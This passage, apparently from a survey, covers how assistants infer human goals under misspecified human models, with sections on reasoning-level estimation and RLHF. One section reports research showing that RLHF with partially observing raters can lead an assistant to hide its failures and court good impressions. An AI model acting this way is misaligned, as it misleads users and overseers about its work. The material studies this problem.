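Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Given a program for the person's behaviour, adding "and they want exactly what they do" or "and they want nothing" takes only a little more code. A realistic explanation is probably longer than these bad ones because it also has to specify all the person's biases. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social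 security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An assistant also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is plausible but unproven.

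A designer therefore has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. People must do this too, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. One such assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that people are more likely to choose better actions. This rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want.

It still leaves the ambiguity Pitis pointed out between precision and the scale of a person's rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the person's real precision is twice what the assistant assumes, every difference between rewards looks twice as large as it is. The assistant still ranks the person's options correctly, but it can go wrong when it compares their rewards with something on a separate scale, such as its own running costs or a second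 person's wishes.

### Which errors does noisy rationality tolerate?

An assistant that assumes noisy rationality can draw the right conclusions even when people don't follow that model's formula. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, such an assistant learns a reward function with the right best policies if the person, in every situation, sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. The probabilities can otherwise be anything, so the result covers, for example, a person who meets these conditions and whose errors are all equally likely.

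An assistant that assumes perfect rationality has to treat every action it sees as one of the best available. If someone makes tea 95% of the time and coffee 5% of the time by mistake, the assistant concludes that they like both equally. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality concludes that they prefer tea.

Sometimes the best option isn't available, and the assistant needs to rank the others. Suppose three drinks are worth 10, 5 and 0 to someone who chooses the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An assistant that uses the noisy rationality model would infer that the second and third drinks are equally good. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assistant must rank every policy correctly, this model can be wrong only about the person's precision.

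The person who doesn't know about the coffee fails even the weaker condition if they love coffee, because the option they choose most often isn't the best one for them. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality can therefore infer goals fairly well when people make random slips, but not when they have blind spots or bad habits.

The inference also fails if the assistant is wrong about how much the person cares about the future. Suppose the assistant assumes that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as a reward now. If the person gains 9 points on entering a hallway and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, the two cancel, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A gain of 9,000 and a loss of 10,000 also cancel. Neither pair would change the person's behaviour on this model, so the assistant can't rule out either. If the true figure is 95%, the larger pair comes to 9,000 − 0.95 × 10,000 = −500,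 and an assistant that had settled on that pair would steer the person away from the hallway for no reason.

Skalse and Abate proved that most natural human models have this problem, and have a similar one if the assistant is wrong about what actions do. Restricting the possible reward functions can help. For instance, the hallway problem disappears if the designer knows that only one event in the task earns a reward.

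### Does a nearly right model give a nearly right goal?

No human model will ever be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a given error in the model can distort the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues proved a discouraging result for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as setting a dimmer switch. For any model and any set of recorded choices, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose people with one particular goal are a billion times likelier than the assistant's model predicts to choose a level within a tiny band around 0.73. If the band is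 narrow enough, they will still hardly ever choose a level in it, so the model is almost perfectly accurate overall. But if the only recorded choice falls in the band, it is strong evidence of that goal, and an assistant using the model won't treat it as such.

As Hong and colleagues point out, such a person would have to be odd in exactly the places where the data happened to fall. Their encouraging result rules this out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Then

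average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, over the situations the person encounters. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If a designer halves the model's error, the limit on the reward error also halves.

The guarantee doesn't cover the person who can't see the coffee. They behave the same way whatever the coffee is worth, so c would have to be zero.

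Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how people flew. The researchers recorded ten people and trained a clone on their combined play. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assistant's human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to the clone, the assistant's estimate of the position improved, with no sudden large errors. This is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, and each step improved the human model in every respect at once, whereas a designer might correct one bias and leave another.

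*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It proved that under noisy rationality, two people can behave almost identically and have nearly opposite reward functions. An assistant would infer that someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time prefers tea and that someone who picks it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference.

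If the person hardly cares which drink they get, this mistake does them very little harm, and Skalse and Abate's distance measure doesn't account for how much the person stands to lose. But a careless person with strong preferences could behave in the same way, and the mistake would do them serious harm.

The two groups' results on discounting also seem to conflict, but both are correct. Hong and colleagues proved that if the assistant is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards, the reward error stays small under their conditions. Skalse and Abate proved that even the slightest mistake about this can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the huge cancelling rewards in the hallway. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely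 holds in practice.

The encouraging result is therefore a better guide when an assistant is estimating a few well-defined quantities and the person's behaviour clearly depends on each of them. It gives little reassurance when the assistant can attribute any value to any event.

### Some biases make people easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the assistant knows what kind of irrationality to expect. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward function against the truth. They started with a perfect planner and changed one part of its calculation at a time to produce people who were noisy, short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses, or convinced that they controlled random events.

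In 20 small, randomly generated tasks, every bias except loss aversion had some setting at which the simulated person's goal was easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. These biases helped because they made behaviour depend more on the goal. For example, a perfectly rational person always chooses the better of two drinks, whether it is slightly better or far better, while a person who chooses noisily picks the worse one less often as the difference grows.

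A driving simulation shows the same effect with short-sightedness. The assistant had to infer which of four goals a driver had from how they merged into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four goals, and the assistant gave the true goal a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For these drivers, the typical probability was 50%.

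These gains depend on the assistant having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' assistant assumed that people with some other bias were noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one case, a short-sighted person noticed only the nearer of two rewards, and the assistant misjudged the farther one, much as the earlier assistant did with the coffee. Chan and colleagues fixed the precision at λ = 10, which may have made the errors worse, because at that value the assistant in the tea example would be practically certain after a single cup.

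An approximate model of the person's bias was often enough for the assistant to do better than it did by assuming noisy rationality. In many cases, this was true when the assistant assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It was also true when the assistant knew that the person was short-sighted but was wrong about the form this took.

The tea example suggests that even a modest allowance for the right bias can help. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the person doesn't know about the coffee, and otherwise assumes noisy rationality with λ = 1. After one cup of tea, it is 73% sure that the coffee is worthless to the person. After ten cups, it is only 54% sure, because a noisy person who knew about the coffee would probably have taken it at least once by then, even if only by mistake, so the long run of tea suggests that the person doesn't know about it.

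### People who are still finding out what they like

A person might also take the tea because they haven't tried the coffee yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an assistant can infer from someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The assistant sees the viewer's choices but not how much they enjoyed each film.

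The only assumption in the first model is that the person learns well enough for their average loss from bad choices to shrink toward zero. In a simple repeated choice, the assistant can then do well by predicting that the person's favourite option is the one they chose last. But no method can reliably infer how much they value the other options. For example, if someone ends up watching only thrillers, their choices may reveal very little about whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

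In the second model, the person makes noisily rational choices based on estimates that become accurate over time. The assistant can recover the values of all the options from how often the person chooses each one, if it knows the person's precision and the sum of the values. The noise helps again, because the person keeps choosing the less attractive options often enough to show how they compare.

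Both results require the person to keep learning until they choose well or judge the options accurately. Someone who would have loved the coffee but never opens the cupboard does neither.

### Is the person acting or teaching?

People who know that an assistant is watching may change their behaviour to help it learn, as when the person in the two-dish kitchen paused to signal a sandwich. Milli and Dragan call a person "literal" if they just pursue the goal and "pedagogic" if they choose actions to inform the robot. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is observing.

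In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and infers whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally good. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. It becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and 100% sure if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If grass is allowed and a literal person happened to take the pavement, the robot that assumed a pedagogic person has permanently ruled out the truth. If the person was pedagogic, the robot that assumed a literal person is only less confident than it could be.

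Milli and Dragan proved that the same asymmetry holds in every common-payoff game. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof takes three steps. First, the pedagogic robot's policy is a best response to the pedagogic person, so switching to the literal robot can't raise the payoff. Second, the pedagogic person adjusts to the literal robot and, by assumption, does at least as well with it as the literal person does. Third, the literal robot's policy is a best response to the literal person, so switching to the pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff.

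It follows that a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that looks for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. The proof works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, so it is safer to assume one level too few than one too many. The Hanabi results fit this pattern. A level-5 agent did badly with a level-1 partner because it read too much into the partner's hints. But a literal robot can still fail badly. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the robot assumed the person was building as if alone, and no move by the person could stop it.

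To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Ho and colleagues told the others that another person would learn from their route and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. This second group was more likely to cross several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

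As the theorem predicts, the least accurate pairing was the pedagogic robot with people who weren't trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. The participants believed they were teaching a person and might have taught a robot differently.

Part of the explanation is that people varied. Only 70% of those trying to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

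An attempted fix gave the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models. The blend predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve.

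## Can an assistant estimate how its partner reasons while they work?

In simulations, assistants often identify a partner's level of reasoning quickly. But the simulated partner nearly always follows one of the models the assistant is choosing between, and real people may not follow any of them.

The designer lists several candidate models of the person, such as level 1 and level 2, or a low and a high precision, and gives each a starting probability. After each action the person takes, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff under the updated probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution did the same with players' habits in Overcooked.

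### One update in the Joint/Solo game

A level-1 person chooses Solo and a level-2 person chooses Joint. Suppose each does the opposite by mistake 10% of the time, and the AI starts at even odds. It predicts a 50% chance of Joint, which is above its threshold of 23%, so it chooses Joint. The person chooses Solo. Then

P(level 1 | Solo) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

For the next round, the predicted chance of Joint is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. This is below the threshold, so the AI switches to Solo.

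Planning against the mixture can lead to a different choice than planning against the most likely candidate. If the AI were only 80% sure of level 1, the predicted chance of Joint would be 26%, and Joint would be worth 5.6 compared with 5.2 for Solo. An AI that assumed level 1 would choose Solo instead. A planner can also prepare a separate plan for each candidate, as *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) does for a robot unsure what a person intends.

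Suppose neither candidate fits the person, who chooses Solo six times and Joint four times over ten rounds. Each Solo multiplies the odds on level 1 by nine and each Joint divides them by nine, so the AI ends with odds of 81 to 1, or 99% sure of level 1. It predicts an 11% chance of Joint and chooses Solo. If the person keeps choosing Joint 40% of the time, Solo earns an average of 4.2, while Joint would have earned 6.4.

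A real level-1 person would choose Joint that often in only about 1.3% of ten-round games. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the candidates with each other. More data can make the problem worse. Over 100 rounds, someone who chose by tossing a coin would typically make one choice about eight more times than the other, which would make the AI practically certain that the person reasons at a particular level.

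Adding a third candidate that chooses at random helps a lot. If all three start out equally likely, the random one reaches a probability of 95% after the same ten rounds. The AI then predicts a 48% chance that its partner will choose Joint, and rightly chooses Joint itself.

### Low precision as a warning

The person in that example may have good reasons, which the AI can't see, for choices that look random. A logit chooser with a precision of zero chooses at random, so a low estimated precision may only mean that the model is wrong.

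*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this fact to make robots cautious. It treated precision as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as the person's rationality. In the paper's example, a small quadcopter flies across a room where someone is walking. The quadcopter assumes that the person is heading for a known spot by the shortest route, with logit noise, and tracks the probability of each of about ten precision values.

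While the person walks as expected, high precision looks likely, the predictions form a narrow band, and the quadcopter can fly fairly close. If the person steps around a coffee spill that the quadcopter doesn't know about, high precision quickly becomes implausible. The predictions spread out in all directions, and the quadcopter has to leave more room because it accepts only plans with a predicted collision risk of 1% or less. Between observations, the quadcopter moves the probabilities slightly back toward equality, so old evidence gradually loses weight. Fisac and colleagues report that this method worked significantly better than using a fixed precision. A follow-up, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), uses only two precision values, one high and one low.

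A low precision estimate can correctly indicate that something is wrong without showing what, as with the tea drinker from the previous section. Suppose the assistant is sure that the person values coffee at 3 and tea at 1, and considers precisions of 0.1 and 2 equally likely. The person, who doesn't know about the coffee, takes tea. Someone with a precision of 2 would do that 1.8% of the time, and someone with a precision of 0.1 would do it 45% of the time, so the assistant becomes 96% sure of the low precision. Even if the person keeps taking tea every time, the assistant never predicts more than a 45% chance that they will take it again.

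A flat prediction is most useful when there is a safe action available, such as keeping away from a pedestrian. A kitchen assistant can't help make soup by keeping away, so when it is uncertain it would do better to ask, or to consider another candidate, such as a person who hasn't seen the coffee. Repeated errors in the same direction are a good sign that a candidate is missing, since independent noise would scatter them.

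The warning can also come too late, because the robot becomes cautious only after the person has done something surprising. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues note that people can always move in ways to which a model assigns too little probability, and that a robot's plan may then look safe when it isn't.

### Guessing a driver's level

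Traffic was an early test for estimating levels of reasoning because drivers at a junction have to predict each other within seconds. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated a self-driving car that met one other driver at an intersection, while overtaking and while merging. The car started by assuming the other driver was equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, with logit noise at both levels. It planned three seconds ahead and required a 99% predicted chance of keeping a safe distance.

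Level-0 drivers in this study treat other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver expects others to do this and drives cautiously, while a level-2 driver expects others to be cautious and pushes ahead. After watching for a few steps, the autonomous car crossed the intersection ahead of the level-1 driver and gave way to the level-2 driver. These demonstrations used simulated drivers who followed the candidate models the car was considering.

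*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) added attitudes to risk to the quantal level-k model. A Markov game is a game with many moves in which the players' choices affect the situation they face next. In this one, two simulated people left a room by different doors and tried not to collide. Both overrated small probabilities and underrated large ones, as people do according to prospect theory, an account of risky choice. From 100 simulated pairs of paths, the paper's algorithm estimated what the players wanted, how they distorted probabilities and which level each was at. It got the level right 86% of the time for one player and 92% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible levels.

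Risk attitudes changed how players at each reasoning level behaved. Level-1 players expected the other player to give way but underestimated the chance of it, so they became more careful. Level-2 players became bolder and succeeded less often. An assistant that doesn't account for risk attitudes could mistake a difference in attitude for a difference in reasoning level.

The same level also means opposite things in the two studies. Level-0 players give way in Tian and colleagues' game, so level 1 is aggressive and level 2 is cautious. The reverse is true of Li and colleagues' drivers. An estimated level describes a person only if the level-0 rule is also known, so an assistant can't pass the number on to a system that uses a different rule.

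The same three researchers, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, later applied quantal level-k to recordings of real traffic in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021). They found that inferring each driver's level along with their goals explained the driving better than assigning one driver to lead and the other to follow. Because the data were recorded, the drivers couldn't react to anything the algorithm concluded.

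### Sharing control of a robot arm

In shared control, a person and a robot steer the same machine at the same time. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, September 2026) estimates the person's level of reasoning during the task. Before the task, the computer builds a set of five human policies. The first describes a person who steers as if the robot did nothing. Each later policy describes a person who best responds to a robot that best responds to the previous policy.

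During the task, the robot doesn't need to measure what the person does. Every fraction of a second, it predicts how the machine would have moved under each of the five policies and compares the predictions with the real motion. It adds up each policy's errors, R, and sets

P(level j) ∝ exp(−βR_j)

where β controls how fast the probabilities respond to errors. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the next short interval, given all five probabilities.

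The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, with no human participants. One was to bring an unstable mathematical system to rest. The other was to move a two-jointed arm to a target position, with the person pushing the end of the arm and the robot driving the joints. For each interval, the simulated person drew a level at random from a fixed distribution over the same five policies.

In the first task, the estimated distribution was close to the true one after eight seconds, and the KL divergence between them had fallen from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042. Estimation was harder in the arm task. One simulated person used level 3 in 83% of the intervals, but after a minute the robot's estimate for level 3 was only 36%, though this was still higher than its estimate for any other level.

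The robot's way of responding had a clearer effect. In the first task, the robot's accumulated cost was 112, compared with 188 for a robot that used the stored response to the most likely level and 155 for one that averaged the stored responses. But it saved effort partly by leaving more to the person, whose effort was 4% and 8% higher than with the other two robots. In the arm task, its cost was 11, compared with about 978,000 and 221,000 for the others. Gaps that large suggest the stored responses were badly suited to the arm.

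All three robots used the same estimates of the person's level, so comparing them doesn't show that estimating it helps. Testing that would require a baseline robot with one fixed human model. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify behaviour outside the bank and assumes a known, unchanging task.

### Proposals that a person can check

Many assistants act by proposing something, such as an edit to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. A user may reject a good edit because it is too long to check. Another September 2026 paper, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, builds this into the human model:

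P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[gain − ρd²]))

The gain is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now, and d is the size of the change. The number ρ measures how hard the user finds it to check large changes, and κ is the precision. This is the Ortega and Braun formula, with a default that leans further toward rejection as d grows.

In the main simulation, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, six steps away. The assistant doesn't know which branch and can make five proposals. At ρ = 0.3 and κ = 1, a proposal to jump straight to the correct end has a gain of 9.5 and a checking cost of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so the user accepts it only 21% of the time. If the assistant proposes the first three steps instead, the user accepts 69% of the time, and then accepts the remaining three steps 96% of the time.

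After each reply, the assistant updates its joint probabilities for the user's goal, ρ and κ. Suppose it already knows the right branch and thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A user with ρ = 0.1 would almost always accept the six-step jump, so one rejection makes the assistant over 99% sure that ρ is 0.3. When it doesn't know the branch, a rejection could mean either that the jump was too big or that it went in the wrong direction.

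Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject. The information in a reply (its Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the reply's probability is to ρ) is

I = κ²d⁴P(accept)[1 − P(accept)]

For a tiny change, ρ barely affects the chance that the user accepts, and the user will almost certainly reject a very large change whatever their ρ, so the reply to either reveals little about ρ. The product of the last two factors is largest when the user is equally likely to accept or reject, but d⁴ is still growing there, so the most informative proposal is a slightly larger change. An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will therefore miss some of the best chances to learn about ρ.

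Their planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from the first reply. It reached the user's goal in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that estimated the same three things but looked only one proposal ahead. In a smaller task, designed so that a low-value first proposal would reveal the user's goal, the two-step planner succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-step planner.

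However, an appendix reports that in the branching task, a planner that looked two proposals ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first reply succeeded 76.5% of the time, well above the full method. Both planners updated their beliefs after real replies, so planning ahead clearly helped in this task, but there was no added benefit from planning in order to learn. The advantage over one-step planners also disappeared when checking was easier.

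The simulated users all followed the formula above, which assumes that the bigger a change is, the more inclined people are to reject it. But some people may accept a long edit because they can't face reading it. An assistant using this model would conclude that they find long edits easy to check.

### Too little data, and a partner who changes

An assistant needs longer to estimate its partner's reasoning level when the candidate levels behave similarly. In the Joint/Solo game at λ = 0.5, quantal level-1 people choose Joint 44% of the time and level-2 people choose it 88% of the time. Starting from even odds, the assistant would need about five to seven rounds to become 95% sure which type its partner is. Level-4 people choose Joint 95% of the time, so telling them from level-2 people would take more than 100 rounds, but the assistant doesn't need to because it should choose Joint with either.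 Estimating a level is worthwhile only when the candidates call for different actions and the task lasts long enough to tell them apart. A level learned in one task may not help in the next, since people's levels vary between games. Precision estimates also depend on the scale of rewards that the assistant assumes.

People also learn about the assistant while it learns about them. In the example at the start of this section, the AI chose Joint and the person chose Solo. The AI concluded that the person was probably at level 1 and switched to Solo. But the person has just seen the AI choose Joint, and may reasonably switch to Joint. If so, they score 0 because each has adapted to the other's last choice.

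Giving less weight to old evidence helps the assistant keep up with such changes, but it limits how much the assistant can ever learn. If each observation counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the assistant has the equivalent of about ten observations, far too few to tell level 2 from level 4. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' method has a setting for this, but they left it off in their experiments, and their simulated people never changed. Li and colleagues also assumed that a driver's level stays fixed.

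The designer could instead add a candidate model in which the person expects the AI to repeat its last action. An AI that gave this model enough weight would choose Joint again after the first round. If the person did switch, both would earn 10 from then on.

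## What model of people do language-model assistants rely on?

Developers build a model of people into a chat or coding assistant when they train it on people's choices between answers, because they have to assume something about how people choose. Unlike the robots in those simulations, the assistant rarely chooses between explicit human models. The underlying language model has also learned from text what to expect of people, and developers rely on this when they have one language model play the user while they train or test another.

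### Raters as noisy choosers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A network called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that accounts for these choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

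P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This formula is noisy rationality with two options and a precision of 1. Jeon and colleagues give the same formula for comparisons, with a precision that the designer can adjust.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 4 to 1, so A's score must be ln 4, or about 1.39, above B's. If 80% also prefer B to a third answer, C, then A's score is 2.77 above C's, and the rule predicts that 94% of raters prefer A to C. If only 85% do, no three scores can match all three percentages, so the reward model's scores can only approximate them.

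An 80–20 split between answers A and B can mean that every rater slightly prefers A but picks B by mistake one time in five, or that 80% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The rule gives A the same lead in both cases, but in the second, an assistant that always gives answer A disappoints the same fifth of its users.

### Where the rule misreads raters

Disagreement between raters can change which answer ranks first. Suppose raters compare a technical, a plain and a brief answer to a medical question. 55% prefer the technical answer, then the plain one, then the brief one. The other 45% prefer the plain answer, then the brief one, then the technical one. Nobody makes mistakes, and raters compare each pair equally often. The best-fitting scores rank the plain answer first and imply that 63% of raters prefer it to the technical one, when only 45% do.

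Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues explained this in 2023 by showing that when the data doesn't record how raters differ, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means by each answer's share of wins against all the others. The result can be reasonable. The plain answer, for example, is a sensible compromise because nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this voting rule, and the result depends on which other answers the raters saw. Without the brief answer, the technical one would win. The researchers' remedy was to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, so that the developer can treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement.

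Raters may also not see everything the assistant did. Suppose a coding assistant's success is worth 4 to the user, an open failure 0, and a hidden failure −1 because the user finds out later. A rater who sees a clean report can't tell a success from a hidden failure. If they think 90% of clean reports are genuine, they value a clean report at 3.5 and prefer the hidden failure to the open one 97% of the time. The reward model then scores the hidden failure 3.5 points higher than the open one, although it is 1 point worse for the user.

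Leon Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that training on such comparisons can lead an assistant to hide its failures or waste effort on making a good impression. A developer who knows what the raters could see, and includes that in the human model, can sometimes recover the true rewards. In other cases, several different sets of rewards fit the comparisons, and collecting more comparisons won't help.

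A third problem is that raters may share a bias. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 to a rater and a wrong one is worth 1.5, but the wrong one seems worth 2.5 because it agrees with the rater's opinion. The rater then picks the wrong answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, raters pick the worse answer less than half the time, so collecting more comparisons only increases the reward model's confidence that the wrong answer is better. As with the tea drinker, lowering the assumed precision would make that confidence grow more slowly but wouldn't correct the mistake.

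### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

The best-known evidence that language models assume people are more rational than they are comes from choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict what people chose in up to 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule.

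The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is partly due to how Liu and colleagues asked the question. GPT-4o made one either-or prediction per problem, while the human figure is the share of people who chose each gamble. A forecaster who knows that 60% of people take the better gamble would predict that gamble every time, without believing that everyone is rational. But the pattern was similar, if slightly weaker, when they asked the models to predict the share. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

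Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but hardly more accurate. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.48 when it answered immediately and 0.61 when it reasoned first. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

The same researchers also had models infer what someone liked from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An assistant like this may seem perceptive to its users and still misjudge them. For example, it might wrongly conclude that someone who drinks tea every day dislikes coffee.

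Newer models seem to make a similar mistake in the two-thirds-of-the-average guessing game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models overestimated how logical their human opponents were, played "too smart" and often lost. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. Two older models made the opposite error in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, where they guessed 50.

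Evidence about how models themselves choose is more mixed. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models risky choices. Models trained to reason chose almost rationally, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key cause of this difference. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, and often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs.

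A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of how it predicts people will choose, since a good poker player can predict how a bad one will play. Together, these studies make it reasonable to suspect at first that a reasoning model overestimates people's rationality, especially in games and gambles. They don't justify applying one fixed correction to every model and task.

### Better assistants can be worse imitations of people

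A base model, which has only learned to continue text, is in effect a behaviour clone of human writers. Post-training, which includes RLHF, turns it into an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses records of psychology experiments on 208,021 people to compare how much probability base models and their post-trained versions assign to people's actual responses.

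The base model did better in almost every comparison. Post-training made models slightly worse on average, by 0.11 standard deviations for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. However, the decline grew with each generation of the Qwen family of open models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

One possible reason comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Developers usually penalise an assistant for moving away from the model it started as. The best policy under that penalty follows piKL's formula. The starting model is the anchor, the answers' scores are the payoffs, and a stronger penalty means a higher temperature. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 80% of raters prefer A. At a temperature of 1, the trained assistant gives A 80% of the time. At 0.25, it gives A 99.6% of the time. This suits a user who wants the more popular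 answer, but if the assistant is supposed to imitate people, it will almost never give the answer that a fifth of them prefer.

Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely responses matched people's choices less often after post-training. The narrowing can't fully explain this, because making a model's most likely response even more likely wouldn't change how often it matched people's choices. Post-training must also have changed which responses were most likely.

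Even so, an assistant may be able to describe a population that it would imitate badly. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked assistants what percentage of people would choose each option, and read base models' predictions directly from their output probabilities. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the assistants usually did better. The best assistant scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability. Instruction training raised scores on questions where most people agreed but lowered them on questions where people were divided. More time to reason did not improve the scores. A developer who uses an assistant to model people should therefore probably ask it for percentages instead of asking it to act as a person.

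Newer assistants still underestimate how much people vary. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. The leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the spread in people's responses. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest figure but ranked first at predicting individuals. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the spread but ranked 18th at predicting individuals.

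Most assistants work with one person at a time, so they mainly need to predict individuals, and those predictions have proved hard to improve. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour and behavioural research, the models' predictions of whole populations improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. Giving a model details such as a person's age, nationality and education doesn't seem to help much either. When Binz and colleagues tried this, the effect on predictions was close to zero. An assistant probably learns more from a user's past choices than from their profile. In BehaviorBench, models predicted survey answers better when they saw a person's other answers instead of only their demographics.

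### Simulated users

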